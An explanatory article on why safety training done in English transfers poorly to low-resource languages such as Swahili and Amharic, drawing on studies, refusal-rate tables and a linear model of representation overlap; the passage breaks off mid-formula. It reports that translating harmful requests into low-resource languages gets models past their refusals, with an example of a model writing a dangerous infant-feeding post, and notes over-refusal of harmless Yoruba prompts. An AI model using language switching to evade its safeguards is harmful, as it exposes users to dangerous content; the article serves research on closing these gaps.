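# Why safety training in English transfers to some languages and not others, and how much depends on pretraining

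## What the claim says, and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to refuse harmful requests through safety training, which comes late in their training and uses mostly English examples. The refusals carry over fairly well to German or Spanish but badly to Swahili or Amharic. Many methods for closing this gap use the model's English behaviour as the pattern for other languages, and they too work best in languages where the model has seen plenty of text. One explanation is that transfer depends on whether the model learned to represent English and the other language in the same way internally during pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage of training.

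In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Swahili to ask Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under twelve months old, who can get botulism from it. The model wrote the post. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts with translations by native speakers, it responded unsafely to 13% of the prompts in English and 46% in Swahili. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) give an example in which ChatGPT declined a request in English to play a rich heir who sneers at the poor, but accepted the same request in Chinese.

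The best figures on the size of the gap across many languages come from Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They gave three open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each of 23 languages, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each answer was a refusal. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages (those with much text available for training), 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

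| Refusal of harmful prompts, in % | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 |
| High-resource average | 85.6 | 94.5 | 83.5 |
| Medium-resource average | 74.4 | 92.5 | 69.8 |
| Low-resource average | 28.8 | 70.3 | 32.5 |
| Swahili | 22.9 | 86.2 | 38.6 |
| Amharic | 4.4 | 72.7 | 9.8 |

The choice of model matters about as much as the language. Gemma refuses a larger share of harmful prompts in Swahili than Llama does in Japanese, a high-resource language in which Llama refuses 57.0%. The refusal rates for low-resource languages are probably slightly too high. When people checked 600 of the judge's labels in those languages, they agreed with 92.5%, and in 32 of the 45 disagreements the judge had labeled a non-refusal as a refusal. All three models date from 2024 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Aziz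 and colleagues caution that frontier models may work differently internally.

### Training stages, layers and resource tiers

Pretraining is the first, large-scale training on raw text. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast corpus, most of it from the web. This stage does not teach the model which requests to refuse. Developers then post-train the model on far less data, using instructions with good answers, human preferences between answers, and safety data in which the right response to a harmful prompt is a refusal. Post-training relies on whatever understanding of a language, such as Swahili or Amharic, the model gained in pretraining.

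A model of this kind is a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which the next layer takes as input and modifies. Researchers usually look at the hidden state of the prompt's last token, because it can draw on the whole prompt and the answer starts from there. The explanation depends on shared representations. Two languages have a shared representation when sentences with the same meaning produce similar hidden states in both. If "How can I build a bomb?" produces nearly the same hidden state at some middle layer in English and in Swahili, then what the later layers have learned to do with that state in English may also work in Swahili, without any Swahili training examples.

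A related quantity is the harmfulness direction, the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Because it is a vector, researchers can measure how far a prompt's hidden state lies along it and compare its direction across languages.

Developers rarely publish the mix of languages in their pretraining data, so resource levels are estimates. Aziz and colleagues base theirs on each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used in many training corpora. They class a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource if it makes up 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. Ten of their languages are high-resource, including English, Polish, Chinese and Japanese. Seven are medium-resource, including Arabic, Korean and Hindi. The low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer,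 Sinhala and Yoruba.

These tiers are a rough guide. A language's share of the web can differ greatly from its share of a particular model's pretraining data. Wang and colleagues point out that Chinese, a top-tier language, made up 0.13% of the pretraining data of Meta's LLaMA-2. Individual results can also depart from the pattern. Yang and colleagues classify Javanese as low-resource, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed on 9% of the MultiJail prompts in Javanese, a lower rate than in English.

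### English as the anchor

English-anchored safety training is post-training that uses a model's English safety behaviour, or its English hidden states, as the target for other languages. *MPO* (2025) uses outputs. It measures how much more strongly the model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one in its dominant language, then trains the model to show the same gap in other languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) uses hidden states. From a small number of example prompts, it computes a transformation that maps the states of harmful prompts in low-resource languages onto the patterns associated with safe behaviour in a language like English. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also anchors to a high-resource language, but trains under 1% of the parameters, those on what it calls safety pathways.

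Transferring safety training from English is attractive because ordinary multilingual safety training needs good examples in every language, and for most languages nobody has them. Transfer assumes that harm means the same thing everywhere, an assumption *MPO* defends by citing the user guidelines of OpenAI and Meta.

### Counting failures in a language left out of training

Transfer is best tested on a held-out language, one that appears in the evaluation but not in the safety training data. If the safety data include Swahili, safer responses in Swahili are weak evidence of transfer from English. Yang and colleagues trained on English, Chinese and Korean and tested on ten languages, seven of them held out. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tests on the same ten languages but trains on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. A Bengali result therefore measures transfer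 in the first study and the effect of direct training in the second.

Even then, "held out" refers only to the researchers' own training. They usually start from a released chat model that has already had some safety training, in languages its maker may not disclose. For example, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, used the chat version of LLaMA-2, and Meta had not disclosed how the model's safety data was distributed across languages.

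The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to handle safely. Another model normally judges the answers, and it may make more errors in some languages than in others. Yang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 200 answers and found that 96.5% were right overall, but only 80% in Swahili. The Swahili figure is uncertain because they checked only about 20 answers per language, but it matters because Swahili is one of the languages the argument is about.

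A larger problem is how to count answers that neither refuse nor help an attacker. Models often produce invalid responses in low-resource languages, meaning text that is incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Shen and colleagues counted these separately. Their following rate is the share of all answers that engage with the prompt, whether by helping or by refusing, and their harmful rate is the share of those engaged answers that are harmful. For GPT-4 in Hausa, the following rate was 76% and the harmful rate was 32%. Out of 100 prompts, that is about 24 harmful answers, 24 irrelevant ones and 52 refusals. From the same outputs, a study that counts only harmful answers as successful attacks would report a success rate of 24%, and a study that also counts unusable answers would report 48%.

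The choice can make a method look better than it is. Yang and colleagues told their judge to class an answer as safe if it contains nothing unsafe, so a model that loses its ability to write Swahili and produces nonsense would score well. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) calls the attack success rate insufficient across languages for a similar reason, and adds a check on whether the model replies in the language of the prompt. Nonsense is neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so the refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%.

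### Three claims in one

The idea that pretraining determines whether English safety training transfers to another language goes back to Shen and colleagues, who traced the bottleneck to that stage. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and lists other explanations alongside uneven pretraining coverage, including a shortage of preference data in those languages and a lack of culturally aware evaluation. Loosely stated, the pretraining explanation also combines three claims, any one of which can be false while the other two are true.

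The necessity claim is that safety training in English transfers to another language only where pretraining gave the two languages shared representations. Yang and colleagues set a similar condition on their own method, which they expect to generalise "provided the base model exhibits sufficient semantic understanding". The sufficiency claim is that where pretraining did produce shared representations, English safety training is enough without safety data in the other language. The irreparability claim is that post-training alone cannot create shared representations where pretraining left them missing.

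A developer who wants a safe model in Amharic would act differently depending on which of the three claims hold. If all three hold, English-anchored training will keep working poorly in Amharic until pretraining includes more Amharic text. If irreparability is false, a much cheaper round of post-training could build the missing link first, and the English refusals could then transfer. If sufficiency is false, even a language with ample pretraining text might need its own safety examples.

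None of this is testable without a way to say how far two languages share a representation. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, offer one for the part that concerns safety. They compute the harmfulness direction in English, *r*(en), and the corresponding difference in another language, *r*(other), at the same layer. The retained component is the percentage of the first that reappears in the second:

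retained component = 100 × [*r*(en) · *r*(other)] / [*r*(en) · *r*(en)]

A value of 100% means that harm shifts the hidden state as far along the English direction as it does in English, zero means no shift along that direction, and a negative value means a shift the opposite way. For literal Swahili translations at layer 16, Oppong and colleagues found 27.3% in Llama and −7.4% in Mistral, another open model. The same language can be partly aligned with English in one model and not in another, so a test of the three claims has to measure each combination of model and language. Because sharing comes in degrees, the necessity claim is most sensibly read as predicting that transfer shrinks as sharing does and comes to almost nothing at the bottom of the scale.

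A held-out language would count against necessity if its hidden states had little in common with those of English, yet English-anchored training lowered its attack success rate about as far as in German or Chinese. The hidden states have to be compared before safety training, because afterwards nobody can tell what pretraining supplied from what safety training added. The improvement also has to consist of real refusals of harmful prompts. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refuses 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba but also 39.8% of harmless ones. Such similar rates give little evidence that the ability to recognize harm has transferred from English.

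A language that clearly shares its representations with English, but in which the model still answers requests it refuses in English, would show that shared representations are not sufficient for transfer. Japanese in Llama is a possible example, because Llama refuses 57.0% of the time in Japanese and 92.7% in English. Japanese makes up a large share of the web, but that doesn't prove that it shares representations with English. It would be a counterexample if a measurement showed that Llama's Japanese and English states lie close together. How much must be shared is also unclear, because researchers disagree about whether a model that answers a harmful prompt in a low-resource language fails to detect the harm or detects it but doesn't act on it.

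Irreparability is a claim that something cannot be done, so one clear success would disprove it, while a failed attempt may only mean that somebody used too little data or the wrong method. The success would have to start from a language whose representations the pretrained model demonstrably does not share with English. Post-training alone would then have to align the hidden states for the two languages and, as a result, make refusals transfer. Further training on large amounts of raw text in the language would not qualify, because that is more pretraining. Training the model to memorize Swahili refusals would not qualify either, because it might make the model safer in Swahili without connecting Swahili to English.

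Methods that move hidden states directly are hard to judge because they can appear to supply the missing alignment. For example, a linear transformation can map Swahili hidden states onto English ones. If harmful and harmless Swahili prompts produce the same distribution of hidden states, however, no such transformation can separate them. Where the method works, the model already distinguished the two kinds of prompt. An experiment would count against irreparability only if it showed that post-training created that distinction.

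## How pretraining gives languages shared representations

Pretraining gives a model similar hidden states for English and German sentences that mean the same thing, even though the training text isn't marked to show which sentences are translations of each other and usually isn't labeled by language. The necessity claim depends on this happening for some languages and not for others, so it matters why it happens.

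The usual explanation starts with next-token prediction. To continue "The capital of France is", a model needs a hidden state from which later layers can work out that the answer is Paris, and it needs the same information to continue the German version. A language model uses one set of parameters for all its languages. It could store the fact separately for English and German, but its parameters are limited, and storing the fact once leaves more of them for other things. For the same weights to retrieve the fact in both languages, the two sentences must have similar hidden states when they reach those weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error, so if sharing reduces it, the two hidden states become more similar.

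The corpus also contains hints about which words in different languages correspond. Names, numbers and web addresses are often the same tokens in many languages. Some pages mix languages, and some put a sentence next to its translation. When a German translation follows an English sentence, the model can use the English to predict the German, so training directly rewards it for connecting the two.

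### Experiments on multilingual encoders

Researchers first tested these ingredients on encoders, models that fill in missing words using the text on both sides. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) studied a 12-layer Google encoder trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They trained it to label parts of speech in one language and tested it in another, much as researchers now test safety training on a held-out language. After training on Urdu, it labeled 91% of Hindi words correctly, although Urdu uses the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari. After training on English, it labeled only 49% of Japanese words correctly. They guessed that transfer came from tokens common to all languages, such as numbers and URLs. The model has to place these tokens in a shared space, which would pull in the words that appear near them, and then the neighbors of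 those words.

Karthikeyan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, tested whether transfer between languages depends on shared tokens. They created "Fake-English" by shifting every character of the English Wikipedia to a different code, which kept the grammar and word statistics of English but left no token in common with any other language. They then pretrained encoders on two languages at a time and tested them on XNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy in Spanish was 72.3% when the training examples were in real English and 70.9% when they were in Fake-English. The switch to Fake-English lowered accuracy by 0.5 points in Hindi and 0.7 in Russian.

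Shared tokens therefore contribute much less to transfer than Pires and colleagues supposed. But the Hindi and Russian results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because those languages use other scripts and shared few tokens with English, which left little overlap to remove. In *When is BERT Multilingual?*, Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021) altered the script, word order and syntax of four languages and found that a lack of shared tokens significantly hurts transfer when the languages also differ in word order.

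Destroying sentence structure reduced accuracy far more. When Karthikeyan and colleagues heavily scrambled the word order in the pretraining text, accuracy in Hindi fell from 59.6% to 43.1%. When they replaced the Spanish, Hindi or Russian text with random words drawn at their normal frequencies, accuracy fell to between 34% and 36%, compared with about 33% for guessing. An encoder seems to match words across languages largely by the other words that appear around them, and it can only learn those patterns from a reasonable amount of real text.

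In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained eight-layer encoders on English paired with French, Russian or Chinese, and varied how much the two languages shared. Removing all shared tokens lowered XNLI accuracy by an average of 1.1 points. Giving each language its own first three layers lowered it by 3.4 points. Giving each its own first six layers and its own token vectors lowered it by 29.6 points and left accuracy in Russian and Chinese close to chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that shared parameters matter most. They hypothesized that representations of different languages have similar shapes even without shared parameters, and that a model saves capacity by aligning them.

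The part about capacity is still unproven. Karthikeyan and colleagues found that depth and a large number of parameters were crucial for transfer, but if a shortage of parameters were the main reason languages share representations, we would expect larger models to share less. A shortage can also hurt performance. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments and found that adding languages makes a model worse at predicting each of them, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality. The penalty was smaller in larger models.

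### Generative models, with and without translations

Better evidence for the similar shapes comes from generative models, the kind behind chatbots. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared small models that had each learned a single language and shared no weights, vocabulary or documents. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that, roughly speaking, is high when sentences that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. Across 36 pairs of languages, the score averaged 0.78 for translated sentences at the last layer, and 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that the pairs no longer matched.

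CKA ignores rotation, so a high score means that two sets of hidden states have the same shape, not that they lie in the same place. Zhou and colleagues used translated sentences to fit a rotation from the English model's states to the German model's. They then put a rotated English state into the German model while it was completing a sentence about a capital city. In most cases, the German model switched to the capital that the English state represented. Text in different languages apparently has enough common structure for separate models to develop similar geometry. If Wu and colleagues are right, the shared weights in joint training also bring the shapes into the same place, without a fitted rotation.

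Deliberately adding translations to the pretraining data seems to contribute little to shared representations. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on 200 billion tokens, 80% English and 20% Finnish. All four got 5% of their text from translation collections, to keep the subject matter comparable, but paired translations made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the total text. The representations of English and Finnish sentences overlapped heavily in the middle layers of every model, including the one given no pairs. A correlation measure that allows for linear differences between the two languages peaked at about 0.7 in all four.

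Translations may still matter. Leino and Tiedemann note that ordinary web text may contain stray translations even after filtering, and that limited model capacity is another possible cause of the shared representations. They also saw signs that the model trained with 5% translations was ahead of the others during the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps. By the end, each model had processed roughly 40 billion tokens of Finnish. A language with a thousandth as much text may never get past the early stage when translations seemed to help, so the result for Finnish may not hold for Yoruba.

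### From language to meaning and back

Languages share representations mostly in a model's middle layers. The first layers process tokens, which differ between languages, so sentences in the same language have similar representations whatever they are about. In the middle layers, sentences with the same meaning have similar representations whatever their language. The last layers have to produce a word in a particular language, so their representations group by language again.

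Leino and Tiedemann saw this in individual neurons. In their 24-layer models, the 1,000 neurons that best distinguished Finnish from English were mostly in the first few and last few layers. Neurons that barely distinguished the two languages peaked in layers 14 and 15, where they made up close to 60% of the total. Pires and colleagues had found that matching between languages declined in the last few layers of their encoder. They suggested the same reason, that the model needs language-specific information to fill in the missing word.

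The middle layers may favor one language over others. Leino and Tiedemann cite a 2024 finding by Wendler and colleagues that Llama 2 uses English as an intermediate step when it translates between two other languages. If that holds more generally, the space that Swahili and English share in such a model is organized mainly around English.

How clearly the pattern appears depends on the measurement. Using CKA, Wu and colleagues found that the early layers of their encoders were more alike across languages than the late ones. This seems to contradict the claim that early layers sort by language, probably because CKA ignores where each language's states lie. English and French sentences can have the same arrangement in an early layer and still occupy separate regions. Weights trained on English examples act on states at their specific locations, so both location and arrangement probably affect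 whether refusals transfer.

### The silhouette score and the semantic bottleneck

Yang and colleagues measured the layer pattern using a set of prompts translated into several languages. They grouped the hidden states at one layer in two ways, by language and by prompt, with all the translations of a prompt in the same group. For each grouping, they computed the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well points fit their groups.

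For a single hidden state *x*, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and let *b* be its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

*s*(*x*) = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The value lies between −1 and 1. It is near 1 when *x* is much closer to its own group than to any other, and negative when another group is closer. A layer's score is the average over all its hidden states.

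In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score for grouping by meaning rises toward the middle layers and then falls, while the score for grouping by language falls and then rises. Yang and colleagues define the semantic bottleneck as the layer where the first exceeds the second by the most:

bottleneck = the layer *l* that maximizes *S*(meaning, *l*) − *S*(language, *l*)

This is also the layer from which they take the signal for their safety training. They located it in seven models.

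| Model | Layers | Bottleneck layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 14 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 19 | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 29 | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 29 | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 21 | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 42 | 65.6% |

The bottleneck's position varies widely between models and doesn't follow size in any simple way. It comes earlier in larger Qwen2.5 models but later in larger Qwen3 models. The result doesn't seem to be an artifact of translation, since Yang and colleagues found much the same pattern in Llama when they replaced GPT-4o's translations with those of Google Translate or NLLB, an open translation model from Meta.

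To see how the score works and what it can miss, suppose each hidden state is a single number. Sentences A and B have different meanings, and each has an English, a German and a Swahili version. The English and German numbers are close for each sentence, but the model barely distinguishes the two Swahili sentences.

| | Hidden state | Silhouette by meaning | Silhouette by language |
|---|---|---|---|
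| English A | 0 | 0.59 | −0.40 |
| English B | 10 | 0.80 | −0.75 |
| German A | 1 | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| German B | 11 | 0.76 | −0.65 |
| Swahili A | 7 | −0.59 | 0.80 |
| Swahili B | 8 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average | | 0.45 | −0.12 |

Swahili A is at 7. Its distances to the other two versions of A are 7 and 6, so their average, *a*, is 6.5. Its distances to the three versions of B are 3, 4 and 1, so their average, *b*, is about 2.67. Its silhouette by meaning is (2.67 − 6.5) / 6.5, or −0.59, which is negative because Swahili A is closer on average to the versions of B than to the other versions of A. When the sentences are grouped by language, Swahili A is 1 away from the other Swahili sentence and on average 5 away from the sentences in either other language, so its silhouette is (5 − 1) / 5, or 0.80.

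The layer as a whole looks well organized by meaning, with a gap of 0.45 − (−0.12), or about 0.56. For the two Swahili sentences alone, the averages are −0.03 by meaning and 0.80 by language, so they group mainly by language. A bottleneck computed over ten languages could hide one or two poorly aligned ones in the same way. Every model also has a bottleneck under this definition, however weak its grouping by meaning, because some layer always has the largest difference. Establishing that a given language takes part in the bottleneck therefore requires the scores for that language, not just evidence that a bottleneck exists.

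### Retrieval and cosine similarity

Sentence retrieval is easier to interpret. It measures how often a sentence's hidden state is closer to that of its correct translation than to those of many other sentences in the other language. Pires and colleagues tested this on 5,000 pairs of English and German sentences. They first added the average difference between the two languages' hidden states to each English state, to correct for any constant offset. In all but the lowest layers, the closest German state then belonged to the correct translation more than half the time.

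von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, use a stricter version called MEXA, which requires the match to work in both directions. With *S*(*i*, *j*) as the similarity between sentence *i* in one language and sentence *j* in the other, the score is the share of sentences for which

*S*(*i*, *i*) > every *S*(*i*, *j*) and every *S*(*j*, *i*) with *j* ≠ *i*

The invented example shows why both directions matter, if distance stands in for similarity. English A is at 0 and English B is at 10, while their Swahili translations are at 7 and 8. Each English sentence is closer to its own translation than to the other Swahili sentence, so the search from English alone gives 100%. But both Swahili sentences are closest to English B, so only the B pair matches in both directions and the two-way test gives 50%.

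MEXA uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers also report the plain average cosine between translations, but this number is easy to misread because a language model's hidden states tend to lie in a narrow region, so nearly any two sentences have a high cosine. Suppose English A is (10, 1), English B is (10, −1) and Swahili A is (10, −0.2). The cosine between Swahili A and its translation, English A, is 0.993, which looks like near-perfect alignment. But its cosine with the wrong sentence, English B, is 0.997. The first component is the same for every sentence and carries no meaning, but it is so large that the cosine barely reflects differences in the second component, which does carry meaning.

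In Leino and Tiedemann's English-Finnish models, the cosine similarity between translations rose sharply after the early layers and stayed high through the middle ones, but so did the similarity between random English and Finnish sentences. Translations scored higher than random pairs, but they also did so in an untrained model, perhaps because translations share names and other tokens. An average cosine similarity between translations therefore means little unless it is compared with the average for mismatched sentences, and preferably with results from an untrained model too.

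Retrieval avoids most of this problem because it only depends on which sentence is closest, but the results vary with the other sentences in the set. Sentences about unrelated subjects are easy to tell apart, so a model could match nearly all of them across two languages and still confuse a request to make a poison with a request for its antidote, which is the kind of distinction that refusals need.

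### Why languages with little text align poorly

A model trained on little Swahili has seen most Swahili words in few contexts. If it matches words across languages by the words around them, as the scrambling experiments suggest, it has little evidence for matching Swahili words to English ones. Its training data also contains fewer names, mixed-language pages and stray translations that connect the two languages. A language that makes up 0.1% of the training tokens contributes roughly 0.1% of the error that training reduces, so other languages largely determine the weights.

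Zhou and colleagues' monolingual models give the clearest evidence that the amount of text matters. Average CKA between languages rose each time the training text per model increased, from 5 MB to 10, 100 and 1,000 MB. The models trained on 5 and 10 MB had 39 million parameters and the others had 125 million, but the steps from 5 to 10 MB and from 100 to 1,000 MB changed only the data.

They also trained on equal amounts of text in Swahili and Amharic, adjusted for how many bytes each language needs to express the same content. At 1,000 MB, English and Swahili reached a CKA of 0.82 at the middle layer. English and French reached 0.86 at the last layer. Shuffled sentences scored 0.24 for both pairs. So nothing about Swahili itself prevents it from developing a geometry like that of English. The result for Amharic is less clear. Its CKA was 0.81, but shuffled sentences already scored 0.41,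 so the part that reflects matching meaning is about a third smaller than for Swahili. Among well-resourced languages, difference in syntax predicted CKA better than the quality of the models did, so the kind of language also matters.

Repeating a small corpus helps only up to a point. Longpre and colleagues note that languages such as Hindi and Swahili have less than 0.3% as many tokens as English in MADLAD-400, a large web corpus, so a model reads the same text many times over. In their formula, a language with *U* distinct tokens that the model reads *D* tokens of, with *D* larger than *U*, counts as

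effective tokens = *U* × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(*D*/*U* − 1))) / λ]

where λ is a constant that they fit to the data. However large *D* becomes, the result stays below *U* × (1 + 1/λ). If λ were 0.5, for instance, a billion tokens of Swahili could never be worth more than three billion. The formula predicts how well a model predicts text, not how its hidden states align, but the two are related. Among Zhou and colleagues' language pairs, models that predicted text better also had more similar geometry.

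The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model sees it, can delay alignment between languages. Most tokenizers give rarer languages few vocabulary entries, so their words break into many small pieces that the model's first layers have to recombine. von Rad and colleagues pretrained 39 models of a billion parameters, some on one language and some on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese, and changed only how a vocabulary of 64,000 entries was divided. English and German first reached a MEXA score of 0.90 at layer 13 of 16 with a tokenizer built for 419 languages, and at layer 10 with one built for just those two. The later layers aligned well with both tokenizers, so the poorer one delayed alignment but did not prevent it. However, all five languages have plenty of text, and a language that also lacks text may not recover in the same way.

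The better alignment in the early layers didn't make the second language more useful to the model. Von Rad and colleagues compared each bilingual model with a monolingual one trained on the same amount of target-language text, and found that the tokenizer hardly changed how much adding the second language helped or hurt. Transfer here means better prediction of raw text during pretraining, not refusals learned in English carrying over to German. Even so, a higher alignment score doesn't prove that anything will transfer.

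## How safety training in English reaches another language

Whether refusals transfer depends on the part of the hidden states that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Two languages can look well aligned overall and still differ in that part. A simple linear model shows why this difference affects transfer.

### A linear model of transfer

Suppose a model decides whether to refuse by computing a refusal score from *h*, the hidden state of the prompt's last token at some middle layer:

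score = *w* · *h*

Here *w* is a vector of weights that training can change, and the model refuses when the score passes a threshold. To refuse the right prompts, it has to give harmful ones higher scores than harmless ones. The average difference between the two in English is

gap(en) = *w* · *r*(en)

where *r*(en) is the English harmfulness direction. Safety training that contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones widens this gap. The quickest way to widen it is to move *w* along *r*(en), so a training step of size η adds η × *r*(en) to *w*. The step uses no Swahili prompts, but Swahili prompts pass through the same weights, so their gap changes too:

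change in gap(other) = η × [*r*(en) · *r*(other)]

The English gap grows by η × [*r*(en) · *r*(en)]. Dividing the change in the other language's gap by this amount gives the share of the English improvement that reaches that language. This share is Oppong and colleagues' retained component, written as a fraction. By their measurements, in Llama, Swahili would get about a quarter of the English improvement, while in Mistral, English training would slightly narrow the Swahili gap.

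If the two directions have the same length, the share equals the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a round of English training widens the English gap by 10. A language with a cosine of 0.9 gains 9, and one with a cosine of 0.2 gains 2, so the latter would need four and a half times as much English training to gain 9. A language with a cosine of zero gains nothing, however much English training there is. If the harmfulness direction in the language with a cosine of 0.2 is also only half as long as in English, its gain drops from 2 to 1.

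### How general similarity can cause over-refusal

The relevant cosine here is between harmfulness directions, not whole hidden states. In the invented example below, every hidden state has a large first component that carries no information about harm. The harmfulness directions of the two other languages have cosines of 0.9 and 0.2 with the English one. The example compares a training step that contrasts harmful and harmless English prompts with one that only raises the score of the harmful English prompt, as training on only refusals would.

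| Prompt | Hidden state | Score change, contrast step | Score change, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (10, 1, 0) | +2.0 | +10.10 |
| English, harmless | (10, −1, 0) | −2.0 | +9.90 |
| Cosine 0.9, harmful | (10, 0.9, 0.44) | +1.8 | +10.09 |
| Cosine 0.9, harmless | (10, −0.9, −0.44) | −1.8 | +9.91 |
| Cosine 0.2, harmful | (10, 0.2, 0.98) | +0.4 | +10.02 |
| Cosine 0.2, harmless | (10, −0.2, −0.98) | −0.4 | +9.98 |

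The harmful prompt in the poorly aligned language has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the harmful English prompt, so the two are nearly identical by a general measure of similarity. But the contrast step widens that language's gap by only 0.8, compared with 4 in English. Training on refusals alone raises every score by about 10 and hardly changes the gaps. If all the scores started 5 below the threshold, the model would refuse every prompt in all three languages after this training, including harmless ones. On a test with only harmful prompts, this would look like perfect transfer.

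Including harmless English prompts in the training data cancels the large common component, but this doesn't fully prevent over-refusal in other languages. Suppose all prompts in the poorly aligned language lie 1.5 further along the second component, perhaps because the language is unfamiliar to the model. The contrast step then raises the harmful prompt's score by 3.4 and the harmless one's by 2.6, both more than the 2.0 for the harmful English prompt, so the model may start refusing harmless requests in that language while still answering them in English. Qwen's similar refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts in Yoruba would fit this account but don't prove it.

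The linear model leaves out several things that affect transfer. It trains only *w*, while real training changes weights in many layers, so the hidden states and both harmfulness directions move as training goes on. It also treats refusal as crossing a threshold, while a real language model has to write the refusal in a language it may write poorly. The gap between average scores doesn't measure their spread, and a gap of 2 separates the two groups well if scores within each group vary by 0.5 but badly if they vary by 10. The formula also gives the change in the gap, not its starting size, and a language that already has a wide gap can be safe with little further transfer.

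### Training on English alone

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the basic prediction in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,835 English prompts with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. They tested the trained model on 180 prompts in ten languages.

| Safe answers, in % | Before | After English DPO | Share of failures removed |
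|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 99.4 | 92 |
| Bengali | 53.3 | 70.6 | 37 |
| Urdu | 33.9 | 50.6 | 25 |
| Pashto | 21.1 | 30.0 | 11 |
| Kurdish | 12.2 | 17.2 | 6 |
| Swahili | 6.1 | 7.2 | 1 |

The improvement in Swahili amounts to two prompts. Bu and colleagues compared hidden states across languages for 20 test prompts and found strong similarity between only a few pairs of languages, and English DPO did not change that. This is what the linear model predicts where overlap is poor, although they measured general similarity, not the overlap between harmfulness directions.

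Part of the Swahili failure may come from incoherent answers rather than a failure to recognize harm. On MultiJail, the same untrained model had an attack success rate of 30.8% in Swahili, so the judge accepted 69% of its answers, compared with 6% on the other test. The two tests use different prompts and also give their judges different instructions. The MultiJail judge accepts any answer without unsafe content, while the other judge also considers whether the answer follows the user's instructions. If many of the Swahili answers were incoherent, a stronger tendency to refuse would not have fixed them.

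Smaller models gained more from English training. Averaged over the ten languages, the share of safe answers rose by 16 percentage points in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, 10 points in the 3-billion model and 7 points in the 7-billion model. In Swahili, the smallest model's share rose from 17% to 41%. Bu and colleagues link this pattern to earlier findings that small models rely more on a space common to all languages, while larger ones develop separate spaces for each language. That would support the idea that limited capacity encourages sharing across languages, but they compared hidden states only in the 7-billion model.

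### Three ways to use English as a target

Many English-anchored methods also train on text in the other language, which can improve safety in that language without relying on transfer from English. In the linear model, a step that contrasts harmful and harmless Swahili prompts widens the Swahili gap by η × [*r*(sw) · *r*(sw)]. This is positive whenever the model separates the two kinds of prompt at all, however little its Swahili and English directions have in common. Whether a method depends on overlap with English is therefore determined by what English contributes to each training step.

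In *MPO*, it contributes a number, the size of the model's preference for a safe answer over an unsafe one, averaged over tokens:

reward gap = (1/*n*(safe)) × log *p*(safe answer) − (1/*n*(unsafe)) × log *p*(unsafe answer)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, and both probabilities are conditional on the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reward gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. This means an average token of a safe answer was 4.9 times as probable as one of an unsafe answer in English, but only 1.05 times as probable in Swahili. The attack success rate was 9% in English and 57% in Swahili. The reward gap is less closely related to the attack success rate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has a larger gap in Swahili than in Bengali but fails on 98% of the Swahili prompts and 69% of the Bengali ones.

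Training minimizes the squared difference between the two languages' gaps:

loss = [β × reward gap(other) − reward gap(en)]²

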